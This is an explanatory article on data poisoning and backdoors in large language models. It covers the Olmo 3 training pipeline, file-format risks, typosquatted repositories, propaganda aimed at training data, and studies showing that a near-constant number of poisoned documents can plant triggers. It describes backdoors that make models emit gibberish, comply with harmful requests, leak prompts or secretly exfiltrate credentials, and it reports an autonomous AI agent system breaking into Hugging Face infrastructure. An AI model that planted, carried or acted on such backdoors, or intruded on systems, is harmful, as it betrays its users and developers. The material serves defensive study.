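# Training data poisoning in large models: curated datasets, provenance tracking and the safetensors format

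## How training data and model files reach a user

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, learns from trillions of words that its developer mostly did not write and cannot read through. Someone who controls a small part of that text may be able to teach the model a habit its developer never intended. The files used to distribute finished models pose a separate danger. Some older formats hold instructions as well as numbers, so whoever prepares such a file can run code on the machine that opens it.

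Developers and users have three main protections. Curation means choosing, filtering, deduplicating and rewriting data before training. Provenance is a record of where data or a model came from and what has happened to it since. Safetensors is a file format that stores a model as a table of contents and raw numbers, with no executable code.

The easiest way to see what each of these can and cannot affect is to follow one model from beginning to end. Olmo 3 is a good example because its developer, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), took the unusual step of publishing the training data, the code and the intermediate versions. Ai2 released it in late 2025 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Olmo 3* that much research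 builds on open-weight models whose developers do not reveal their training data. For those models, an outsider can see only the last few of the steps described below.

### From the web to a corpus

A model's corpus is the text it trains on. Most of Olmo 3's corpus comes from Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies a large sample of the public web and gives the copies away. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that one crawl gathered 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains in two weeks.

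Almost anyone can alter web data before a crawler collects it, without breaking into anything. The owner of a domain decides what the crawler finds there, and anyone with permission to edit a page on someone else's site can change that page. Partly for this reason, IC3's *AI Data Security*, joint government guidance published in May 2025, recommends digital signatures and provenance tracking for training data. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025), summarising the guidance, describes "frontrunning" poisoning, in which an attacker anticipates a collection and plants material before it happens. The guidance also covers "split-view" poisoning, which affects datasets that are lists of web addresses, because a page can change between the day someone compiles the list and the day a developer downloads it. If the attacker owns the site, neither the developer nor anyone upstream has any reason to notice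 the change.

Detection therefore depends on the developer's filters. Ai2 started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl archives. Its filters removed pages on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive, too full of symbols or not in English. That left 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies reduced the total to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies reduced it to 9.8 billion. A last pass removed long passages that recurred across the collection, leaving 9.7 billion. Small automatic classifiers then sorted the remaining documents by topic and scored them for quality. Ai2 dropped low-scoring text and repeated some of the best up to seven times. It trained on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those it started with.

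The filters are strict, but they select for readable, varied, useful English. None of the steps that Ettinger and colleagues describe checks for planted documents. People cannot check them all by hand either, since reading 3.15 billion documents at one second each would take about a hundred years.

Ai2 also got some of the corpus at second or third hand. It took the mathematical papers from the Proof-Pile-2 dataset, whose makers had taken them from another dataset, RedPajama. The computer code came from someone else's selection of public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Each intermediary could have changed something, deliberately or by accident, and Ai2 would have had to rely on that intermediary's records to find out.

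### Training

Software then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions. The full Olmo 3 mix contains 5.93 trillion tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives its size as about 23.7 terabytes, at four bytes per token. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, trained on 5.5 trillion of these tokens.

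During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at a given moment. A further stage, midtraining, uses 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. Other models wrote much of this text, so whoever built or altered those models has some influence on what Olmo 3 learned. The 32-billion-parameter model went through midtraining twice in parallel, and Ai2 merged the two results. The released base model is a merger of four checkpoints, according to Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 32B*, the documentation page that accompanies the files.

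Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant, largely through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific dataset. Ai2 first used examples of good answers, then pairs of better and worse answers, and finally exercises that the model attempts and a program marks. This data totals about 45 billion tokens, equal to less than one per cent of the pretraining mix.

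Banerjee, a researcher at the policy institute IAPS, notes that pretraining data comes largely from public sources, so an outsider can try to poison it but cannot control whether the poison survives filtering or later training. Most post-training data is private, so an attacker generally needs inside access to poison it, and Banerjee expects such attacks to succeed more often because of that access. An insider or intruder could also edit the weights directly. Crude edits should be detectable, because developers log how well each checkpoint predicts text and a damaged one does visibly worse. However, Banerjee would not be surprised if developers in a hurry skipped the comparison.

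A backdoor is harder to spot because it is a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. When Microsoft introduced a scanner for backdoored models in February 2026, it noted that they behave normally under almost all conditions. A backdoored model could therefore pass all of the developer's ordinary tests.

### From the developer's disk to the user's memory

When training ends, the model exists as arrays of numbers in the memory of a computer cluster. Turning them into a file is called serialization, and turning the file back into arrays is called deserialization. A model with 32 billion weights at two bytes each takes up about 64 gigabytes. Pickle, Python's general serialization format, stores a list of instructions that the computer carries out when it opens the file. Safetensors, which the company Hugging Face introduced in 2022, has no place for instructions,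 and *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) credits this simple layout with preventing code execution entirely. The study also examines code that publishers ship alongside the weights, which can still run when the model is loaded.

Ai2 sends users to Hugging Face for these files instead of distributing them from its own site. Hugging Face runs the best-known model hub, a website where publishers post models and others download them. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) counted more than 2.1 million models there. Once a file is on the hub, someone who has stolen the publisher's password or broken into the hub could replace it.

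In July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents got into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the entry to a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine meant only to process it. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. According to its documentation page *Malware Scanning*, Hugging Face scans every file at each change. Its *Pickle Scanning* page describes a special check on pickle files and warns that the check is "not 100% foolproof".

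A user can check for a swapped file by comparing hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice it changes if any byte of the file changes. Hugging Face displays a hash for each large file. If the downloaded copy has the same hash, nothing changed in transit. But the hub computes the displayed hash from whatever file it currently stores, so if an attacker replaces the file there, the displayed hash will match the replacement. To detect this, the user needs a hash from before the swap or from somewhere the attacker cannot reach.

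A hash mismatch doesn't show why a file differs. *BadNets* (2017), an early study of backdoors in image-recognition networks, found a public model whose file matched neither the hash its author had posted nor an earlier one in the page's history. Most likely, the author had updated the model and forgotten to update the hash. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, where the main version of the smallest model had different hashes from the midtraining checkpoint it should have matched. There is no sign of an attack, but the difference came to light only when a research project compared checkpoints, which suggests that people rarely check.

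A digital signature links a file's hash to its publisher. The publisher computes the hash and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's owner signed it and that the file is unchanged. *Sentry* (2025), which proposes a signing system for models and datasets, describes the purpose as letting users verify that nobody tampered with the file in transit. Signing is becoming more common, but someone has to check the signature. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), whoever downloads them must still verify the signatures manually.

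Most people download a model with one line of Python that gives its name and fetches whatever the publisher's main version is that day. Users can instead specify an exact version. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the snapshot hash of every Olmo model it used, so that others can fetch exactly the same files.

Many users never run the publisher's file. A 64-gigabyte model does not fit on an ordinary computer, so volunteers and companies post quantized copies, which store each weight with fewer bits. The publisher's signature does not cover these copies. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantized copies. Two held no model file, and none of the other 198 included enough information about the conversion for an outsider to reproduce the file byte for byte. Liu and Tsai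 reproduced a handful of the files by guessing the missing settings, but a user who simply downloads a copy has to trust whoever converted it.

The last step is loading, when a program on the user's machine opens the file and rebuilds the arrays. Anything the file's author put in it takes effect at this point. If the file contains code and the format allows it to run, that code generally has the same access to the machine as the program that opened the file. Only the user is in a position to notice a problem, and it may already be too late to prevent harm.

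### Three questions about a downloaded model

Security researchers begin by writing down a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what the attacker can access and what the attacker wants. Digregorio and colleagues assume an attacker who crafts a malicious model file to run code on the victim's computer. Liu and Tsai assume a dishonest converter who starts from harmless weights and publishes something else. They acknowledge that if the original weights were already malicious and the converter was honest, repeating the conversion would reveal nothing, because it would reproduce the bad model exactly. Both threat models are reasonable, but a defence against one attacker can be useless against the other.

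Given these differences, a careful user would want to know whether anyone trained the model to do something harmful, whether the file is identical to the one the publisher released, and whether opening it runs code. A reassuring answer to one of these questions does not settle the other two.

Even if a model learned nothing harmful in training, users can still be harmed if they download an imitation of it and run the code that comes with it. In May 2026 the security firm HiddenLayer found a repository with a similar name to OpenAI's Privacy Filter. It had copied the model's documentation almost word for word and added a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines (*Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). The page showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer judged that the figure was almost certainly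 inflated, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*.

Hugging Face states in its documentation that a signed upload guarantees a file's origin but not its safety. Liu and Tsai point out that a converter who plants a backdoor can sign the resulting file, and the signature will be as valid as an honest converter's. The same converter could also sign a pickle file that runs code.

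The final example is a file that runs no code when opened. The Hugging Face user yujiepan offers *olmo-3 / model.safetensors*, a 3.24-megabyte file in the safetensors format. It is a tiny model for testing software, and there is no sign of bad intent. It is plainly not one of Ai2's releases, which are thousands of times larger, but the format is the same. A safetensors file does not establish who made it, and it can hold the weights of a poisoned model as easily as those of a clean one.

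If these questions are separate, each protection should address only some of them. Curation addresses what the model learned. Provenance addresses whether the file is the one the publisher released. It also partly addresses what the model learned, because a record of the training data gives investigators something to inspect and lets a developer refuse sources it cannot trace. A safe format addresses only whether opening the file runs code. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) make a similar distinction between claims about how a model was trained and claims about the distributed file. They accept that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor.

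This division of labour needs testing, and it may overstate what each safeguard does. Filters built to find bad prose may miss a well-written planted document. Provenance records may be missing, or nobody may check them. A safe format's narrow guarantee covers only one file, and a model usually comes with several.

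## What counts as poisoning and what counts as a backdoor

In data poisoning, an attacker changes the training data to have a particular effect on the trained model. Attackers tried this on Gmail's spam filter around 2016. Google kept updating the filter with newly received mail, and according to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, attackers sent millions of emails to shift what the filter counted as spam, so that later malicious messages would get through. NIST also cites Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew in less than a day because users had poisoned it through conversation. Both systems learned continuously from strangers, so an attacker could watch the result and try again, whereas someone who posts text for a future language model may wait months to find out whether it had any effect.

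Several other problems look similar but lack one of these parts. Poor data, for example, involves no attacker. The web contains many honest mistakes, and a model trained on them may repeat them with confidence. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, class this mainly as a reliability problem rather than a security one.

Prompt injection is a deliberate attack, but it doesn't change the training data. The attacker hides instructions in something the model reads while in use, such as a web page or an email, and the effect normally ends when that text is no longer in the model's input. Apostol Vassilev of NIST also distinguishes attacks at training time from attacks at inference time, when the finished model is answering.

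An attacker can also edit the finished weights. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) cites one such method, Concept-ROT, which makes prompts about a chosen concept trigger the attacker's behaviour. The resulting model may be as dangerous as one trained on poisoned data, but searching the training data won't reveal the cause. NIST calls this "model poisoning" and also uses the term for model components that carry malicious code. Malware in a model file is a separate danger, though, because it would work even if the weights were random.

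### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

The trigger for a backdoor is often a string of characters, but it can be almost anything a model can recognise. Li and colleagues list writing styles among the triggers researchers have used, and NIST mentions a face-recognition attack that used sunglasses and earrings as triggers.

"Poisoning" describes what someone did to the data, and "backdoor" describes how the model behaves. Either can occur alone. Editing weights can create a backdoor without poisoning, and poisoning can slant a model's answers for everyone, with no hidden condition.

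*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) uses three measures to evaluate backdoors. In one experiment, the backdoor made a model switch from English to German. The attack success rate was the share of responses that switched when the trigger was present. Clean accuracy was the share that stayed in English when there was no trigger. Near-trigger accuracy was the share that stayed in English when the prompt contained a string similar but not identical to the trigger. An attacker wants all three to be close to 100%. If near-trigger accuracy is low, people may discover the backdoor by accident.

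The name "clean accuracy" is slightly misleading, because the metric measures how often the attacker's behaviour is absent. A model could have perfect clean accuracy and still get most of its sums wrong.

An invented example shows how a model can do well on every ordinary test and still have a backdoor. Suppose someone who knows the trigger tries a model 1,000 times on each kind of input:

| Input | Times the attacker's behaviour appears | Measure |
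|---|---|---|
| Contains the trigger | 950 of 1,000 | Attack success rate: 95% |
| Ordinary | 0 of 1,000 | Clean accuracy: 100% |
| Contains a near miss | 20 of 1,000 | Near-trigger accuracy: 98% |

Now suppose the developer does not know the trigger and tests the same model on 20,000 benchmark questions. If the trigger turns up by chance in one prompt in 10 million, the odds that any question contains it are about 1 in 500. If one did, a wrong answer would lower the score by 0.005 percentage points, which nobody would notice. The developer would need about 30 million prompts for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger once, while an attacker who knows it needs only one. Someone would still have to notice that the model's reply was unusual.

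In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than the clean ones. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) compared 12 poisoned models with their originals on three standard benchmarks. The scores differed by one percentage point on average and by at most 3.4.

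Attack success rates from different studies are hard to compare because the studies count successes differently. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) try each prompt 32 times for their main measure and count a success if at least one attempt produces the attacker's behaviour. This makes sense for an attacker who gets many tries, but it can give much higher rates than counting single responses, as Souly and colleagues do. A backdoor with an independent 2% chance of working on each attempt would score about 48% by the first method and 2% by the second.

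### Why training produces a backdoor

During pretraining, the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the next token. If a fraction ε of the training tokens are poisoned, the average loss is:

average loss = (1 − ε) × loss on clean text + ε × loss on poisoned text

Suppose one token in 100,000 is poisoned, and learning to link the trigger with the attacker's behaviour cuts the loss on those tokens from 8 to 2. The average loss falls by only 0.00006, but training does not require a minimum improvement. Whenever a poisoned document comes up, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to predict it better. Clean documents do not contain the trigger, so nothing in them directly contradicts the association. A large model can learn to respond to the trigger while its other predictions stay almost unchanged.

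Models learn harmless associations in the same way. A letter that opens "Dear Sir or Madam" often closes "Yours faithfully", and a model that learns this will predict letters better without getting worse at other text. NIST cites research showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data. Defenders cannot simply make training ignore rare, consistent patterns, because much of what a model usefully learns consists of such patterns.

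Further training mostly leaves a backdoor intact, but later updates can disturb the weights that link the trigger to the behavior. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean text slowly lowered the attack success rate of their language-switching backdoor. The trigger and behavior also have to appear together often enough for the model to learn the link, though 250 documents sufficed for the gibberish backdoor in every size of model they pretrained.

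### What attackers try to achieve

The simplest published aim is output collapse, in which the model produces gibberish. Zhang and colleagues achieved this for up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, even after post-training. An attacker could try to make a model always produce gibberish, even without a trigger, but the developer would notice at once. NIST calls such general damage "availability poisoning" and notes that ordinary performance measures usually reveal it.

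Another aim is to make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The attacker needs a trigger for this too, since a model that complied with every harmful request would fail its developer's safety tests. Attackers who want the model to leak private instructions also need a trigger. Zhang and colleagues trained models to repeat their prompt when a trigger appeared, which could expose a company's confidential instructions or a user's data.

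Poisoning can also target the actions of agents, which are models that can act as well as write. Hu and colleagues use the term "agentic backdoor" for a backdoor that results in an action, such as running a command on the user's computer. Here again, a trigger keeps the behaviour hidden in ordinary tests.

Poisoning meant to slant a model's beliefs needs no trigger. A trigger would defeat the purpose, because the attacker wants to reach every user who asks about the subject. Zhang and colleagues poisoned models to favour one side of each pair in a set of 50 product pairs and 50 factual pairs. For the factual pairs, they always planted the wrong answer. They counted the attack as successful if the model gave a higher probability to the planted answer than to its rival.

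The attack that Sun and colleagues study is harder to classify. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones, so that the models would insert a chosen year, animal, place or name into a particular kind of writing, such as a poem. The attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average across all variants, and 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% in their most vulnerable variant. On unrelated tasks, the chosen item appeared in about 0.5% of outputs. Sun and colleagues call the attack trigger-free because the attacker adds nothing to the prompt. But the behaviour still depends on the kind of writing requested, and under the broader definition in *Localize-and-Detect* the request for a poem could count as the activation condition.

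For a tester, whether an attack is called poisoning or a backdoor matters less than whether ordinary use will meet the condition and whether anyone will recognise the behaviour. If a model has been trained to mention a particular country when asked for a poem, many people will meet the condition, but few would suspect an attack.

### Protesters who publish corrupted data

Some people poison data openly, as a protest. In January 2026 Futurism reported the launch of Poison Fountain, a project that tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect corrupted training data. One source told The Register, a technology news site, that members of the project worked for major US AI companies. Red Hot Cyber, also drawing on The Register, said that five people were involved and that the pages probably contained code with subtle logic errors. By August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt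 ChatGPT and Gemini* was describing a growing online movement, which it treated as both a protest and a security concern.

An older tool, Nepenthes, has a more mixed purpose. It leads crawlers into an endless maze of pages and can feed them machine-made gibberish designed to poison models, according to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*. Its creator, who goes by Aaron, had watched Facebook's crawler make more than 30 million requests to his site and wanted to give "teeth" to robots.txt, the file site owners use to tell crawlers where they may go.

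Both projects fit the definition of attempted poisoning, which depends on what the data is meant to do to the model. This holds even when the motive is sympathetic, as with a site owner whose server is struggling. Neither project needs a backdoor, because the aim is to make models worse for everyone.

The study by Souly and colleagues showed that a small number of documents could affect a large model, which encourages Poison Fountain's supporters. It supports their case less than it seems to, because those documents taught the models to produce gibberish after one trigger, and the models otherwise behaved normally. Making a model generally less reliable is a much broader effect, and NIST warns that simple attempts at it may require poisoning a large percentage of the training data. To show that a protest had worked, someone would have to compare models trained with and without the protesters'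 pages.

### Propaganda that may or may not target models

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed it in February 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on building a multilingual model, says that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to flood training data rather than attract human readers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported similar conclusions from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, and the American Sunlight Project, a research group. This tactic is called "LLM grooming".

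If that is the network's purpose, it is attempting data poisoning. Whether the attempt works is much less clear. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. A peer-reviewed study, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts, had used obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and had counted some answers as repeating the claims even though they flagged them as disinformation.

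The study then ran its own test in April 2025, submitting 13 prompts from Manchester and Bern to four chatbots and repeating them to get 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers cited Pravda sites, but only four of those used the link to support disinformation. Almost all the citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The study therefore attributes the results to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, and finds little evidence of grooming.

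The low figures are reassuring, although the test used only 13 prompts. The study's choice between grooming and data voids as explanations is less convincing, because it depends on the assumption that successful grooming would produce Pravda citations across many kinds of question. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the research organisation ISD, cites earlier findings that hostile states may be deliberately targeting data voids. Such targeting would produce the same narrow pattern that the study found.

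Both sets of results are also limited as evidence about training. The chatbots in the April test could search the web, so one that links to a Pravda page may have found it moments earlier, and its weights may contain nothing from the network. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) distinguishes search from training and points out that a developer can block a site from search results but has no similarly simple remedy once a model has trained on it.

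DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, looked for the network in Common Crawl instead. It found 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even compared with a single crawl of roughly 2 billion pages, 40,000 is only about one page in 50,000. DFRLab could not test these pages' effect because the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before most of them existed.

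DFRLab did test older propaganda, by giving the model the opening of an article and checking whether it could continue the text. The model reproduced almost word for word an article from the Russian state outlet RT that Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. But DFRLab could not recover anything from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian operation, despite nearly 10,000 archived pages. Evidently, a model may not memorise an archived text, or even train on it. A model that has memorised an article also won't necessarily repeat its claims in answer to an ordinary question. DFRLab's prediction that Pravda material "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" goes further than these tests can support.

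There is better evidence that ordinary state media affects models. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that models give more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is only a correlation, since languages and countries differ in many other ways, so they also studied China's state media in several ways, from measuring its presence in open training corpora to running pretraining experiments and testing commercial models. In Good Authority, they concede that no single study could prove the claim but argue that the studies together make a compelling case.

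State media have the most potential to influence models in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matched web-crawl data to a database of state-controlled outlets and found that state media supplied up to 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

Governments produce much of this material for human audiences, and would do so if language models had never been invented. Unless someone intends it to change a model, it is not data poisoning, however strongly it affects the model's answers. With the Pravda network, the intention seems likely, but nobody has yet shown an effect on trained weights. A definition that depends on intent is useful for deciding whom to blame, but less useful to a developer choosing data, who has only the text to go on. *TildeOpen LLM* describes filtering Russian-language data by topic, partly because Russian law restricts what people may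 publish on some subjects. Such a filter can remove one-sided text without anyone having to establish why its author wrote it.

### Triggers that owners plant

A model's owner can use a backdoor to identify copies of the model. The owner trains the model to give an unusual reply to a secret phrase and later tries the phrase on a model they suspect is a copy. The reply counts as evidence only if the owner also shows that unrelated models do not give it.

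This is a backdoor by all three measures, but it is not an attack on the model, because the person who changed the training data is entitled to decide how the model behaves. A customer may find that distinction hard to apply, because an undisclosed trigger for identification looks much like one that an intruder planted, at least until somebody discovers what it does.

Defenders also use triggers. *P2P* (2025) considers a developer who must rely on outside datasets that may contain backdoors. It proposes countering the malicious backdoors by fine-tuning the model with the defender's own harmless triggers, which it calls "benign backdoors".

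Zhang and colleagues suggest a use that is harder to classify. If a model produced gibberish whenever a certain trigger appeared in its input, publishers could protect their copyright by putting the trigger on their pages to stop the model from using their work. But somebody would first have to train the model to behave this way, and if they did so by planting documents in its training data without permission, the developer would have good reason to call it poisoning.

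## How many poisoned documents it takes

Until late 2025, research on poisoning pretraining data suggested that large models were protected by their size. The argument went like this:

1. To plant a backdoor, an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, whatever the size of the model.
2. Larger models train on more data.
3. An attacker cannot place more text in the data just because the model is larger.
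4. Therefore, larger models are harder to poison.

Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of their models' training data. For a small model trained on 12 billion tokens, that is 12 million tokens, which one person with a computer could generate. For Olmo 3, trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, it is 5.5 billion tokens, or more than three million documents of about 1,700 tokens each.

Souly and colleagues accepted that larger models train on more data, but rejected the claim that an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of it. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that claim without testing it. Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same amount of text, so a given share always meant the same amount of poison, and they could not tell whether the share or the amount mattered.

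The assumption was reasonable, because more clean text between poisoned documents might give training more opportunity to overwrite what the model had learned from them. But larger models also learn more from each example, and only an experiment could show which effect would be larger.

### Seventy-two models

The AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute ran the experiment together. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as many tokens, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

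The team trained each of the eight combinations of model and dataset with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the data. They repeated every run with three random seeds, which gives 72 models. The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger.

To measure gibberish, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which is calculated from the probability the model gave to each token:

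perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability of one token, and the average is over all the tokens in the text. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Perplexity stays low when a model writes ordinary prose, because most of the tokens it picks have a fairly high probability. It rises sharply when the model produces random tokens, because the probability is spread over thousands of options.

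The team had each model continue 300 pieces of text, with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexities. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was noticeably degraded at that level. This cutoff is a judgement, but the results don't depend much on it. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the attack failed at every size with 100.

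The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. As a share of the standard dataset for each model, that is:

| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

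The smallest model seems to have been the least affected by 250 poisoned documents, even though they made up a far larger share of its training data. Charts published by Anthropic show that perplexity rose by about 240 in the 600-million-parameter model and by more than 400 in the larger ones. With 500 documents, the differences between sizes nearly disappeared. If success depended on the poison's share of the data, an attack that took 250 documents on the smallest model would have taken about 5,400 on the largest.

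Model size and clean data increased together in these comparisons, so extra clean data might still dilute the poison, with larger models learning just fast enough to compensate. The runs on half and double the data help to rule this out, because the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents even when the clean data varied fourfold and the model stayed the same.

The well-known figure of 250 poisoned documents is the smaller of the two amounts that worked. The team tested nothing between 100 and 250. In the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity after the trigger began to rise once training had included 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the minimum for those models may be well below 250.

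### Documents or training steps?

Pretraining dozens of models is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran their follow-up experiments on Pythia, a family of open models. Pythia's developers published its checkpoints together with the state of the training program, so other people can resume training partway through. Souly's team took the model with 6.9 billion weights from halfway through its training and continued training it on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. This time the backdoor switched the model's output from English to German, a more specific change than producing gibberish.

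Attack success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. Runs with very different shares had similar success rates once they had trained on the same number of poisoned examples, though runs with lower shares took longer to reach that number.

The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when the team packed many of them into the same batch. The team hypothesizes that the model needs a certain number of successive weight adjustments on poisoned data. Each Pythia batch holds 1,024 examples and produces one adjustment, so 1,000 poisoned examples produce about two adjustments if they make up half of each batch, and about ten if they make up a tenth.

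This would help explain the main result. When 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through billions of tokens, most land in different batches, so the model gets about 250 separate pushes towards the backdoor. Adding clean batches in between does not reduce that number, although long clean training can slowly weaken a backdoor.

Another of the team's tests suggests that the number of adjustments doesn't fully explain the result either. They took Pythia checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through training, from halfway and from almost the end, and trained each on batches that were entirely poisoned. All three learned to switch languages after four batches, regardless of how much clean data they had already seen. Four batches contain about 4,000 examples but produce only four adjustments. Apparently a few adjustments based on many poisoned examples each can replace many adjustments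 based on a few each, so there may be no single quantity that stays constant however the data is arranged.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for why such small shares can work. It analyses a classifier with a single artificial neuron and calculates how strong a trigger must be (how far it must shift the input) when a small share π of one class of training examples is poisoned. If the model can only weigh fixed features of its input, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2). If it can learn a new feature that detects the trigger, the strength grows only as π^(−1/4). Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of 10,000 would require a trigger 100 times stronger with fixed features, but only 10 times stronger if the model can learn the new feature.

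They call this consistent with the findings on language models, which is fair, but it does not fully explain them. In their formula, a smaller share of poisoned data still makes the attack less effective. Souly and colleagues cut the share by a factor of about 20 without changing the trigger and saw no drop in effectiveness. A single neuron sorting inputs into two classes is also far simpler than a language model.

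### The number in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so it is easier to test whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned examples or their number. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the attack worked.

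The same pattern held when researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's public service. For the language-switching backdoor, the attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

The paper also fits a formula to the GPT-3.5 Turbo results, where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

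attack success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Solving for β shows that the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows extremely slowly with the dataset's size, as the logarithm of the logarithm of n. For an 80% success rate, increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 raises the required number by only about a sixth. The published constants are too rounded to calculate the number itself, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the same data. But in fine-tuning, the required number does seem to rise slightly with more clean data, which explains the word "near" in the paper's title.

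Other training settings matter much more. The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each adjustment. When the team lowered it by a factor of 16, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. If the learning rate fell steadily during fine-tuning, poison placed at the very end had little effect because the weights were barely moving by then. An attacker who contributes examples to someone else's dataset usually can't control the learning rate or where the examples appear in training.

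### Later studies find different numbers

Several teams have since repeated the fine-tuning result with other models and other backdoors. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) studies a backdoor that makes models more willing to answer harmful requests. It reports a sharp threshold at about 50 poisoned examples, which hardly changed between datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 examples or between models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights. *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers* (Bowers, Ali and colleagues, 2026) covers the classifiers that developers use to screen out dangerous requests and answers. It also reports that a small, constant number of examples could plant a backdoor regardless of the size of the training set, though doing so tended to make the classifier less robust.

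Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough of these tests in *SilentCall*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model 161 times to create an agent that secretly leaks its user's credentials, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that threshold, even when they made up almost half of the data. Runs with about 1,000 or more usually did.

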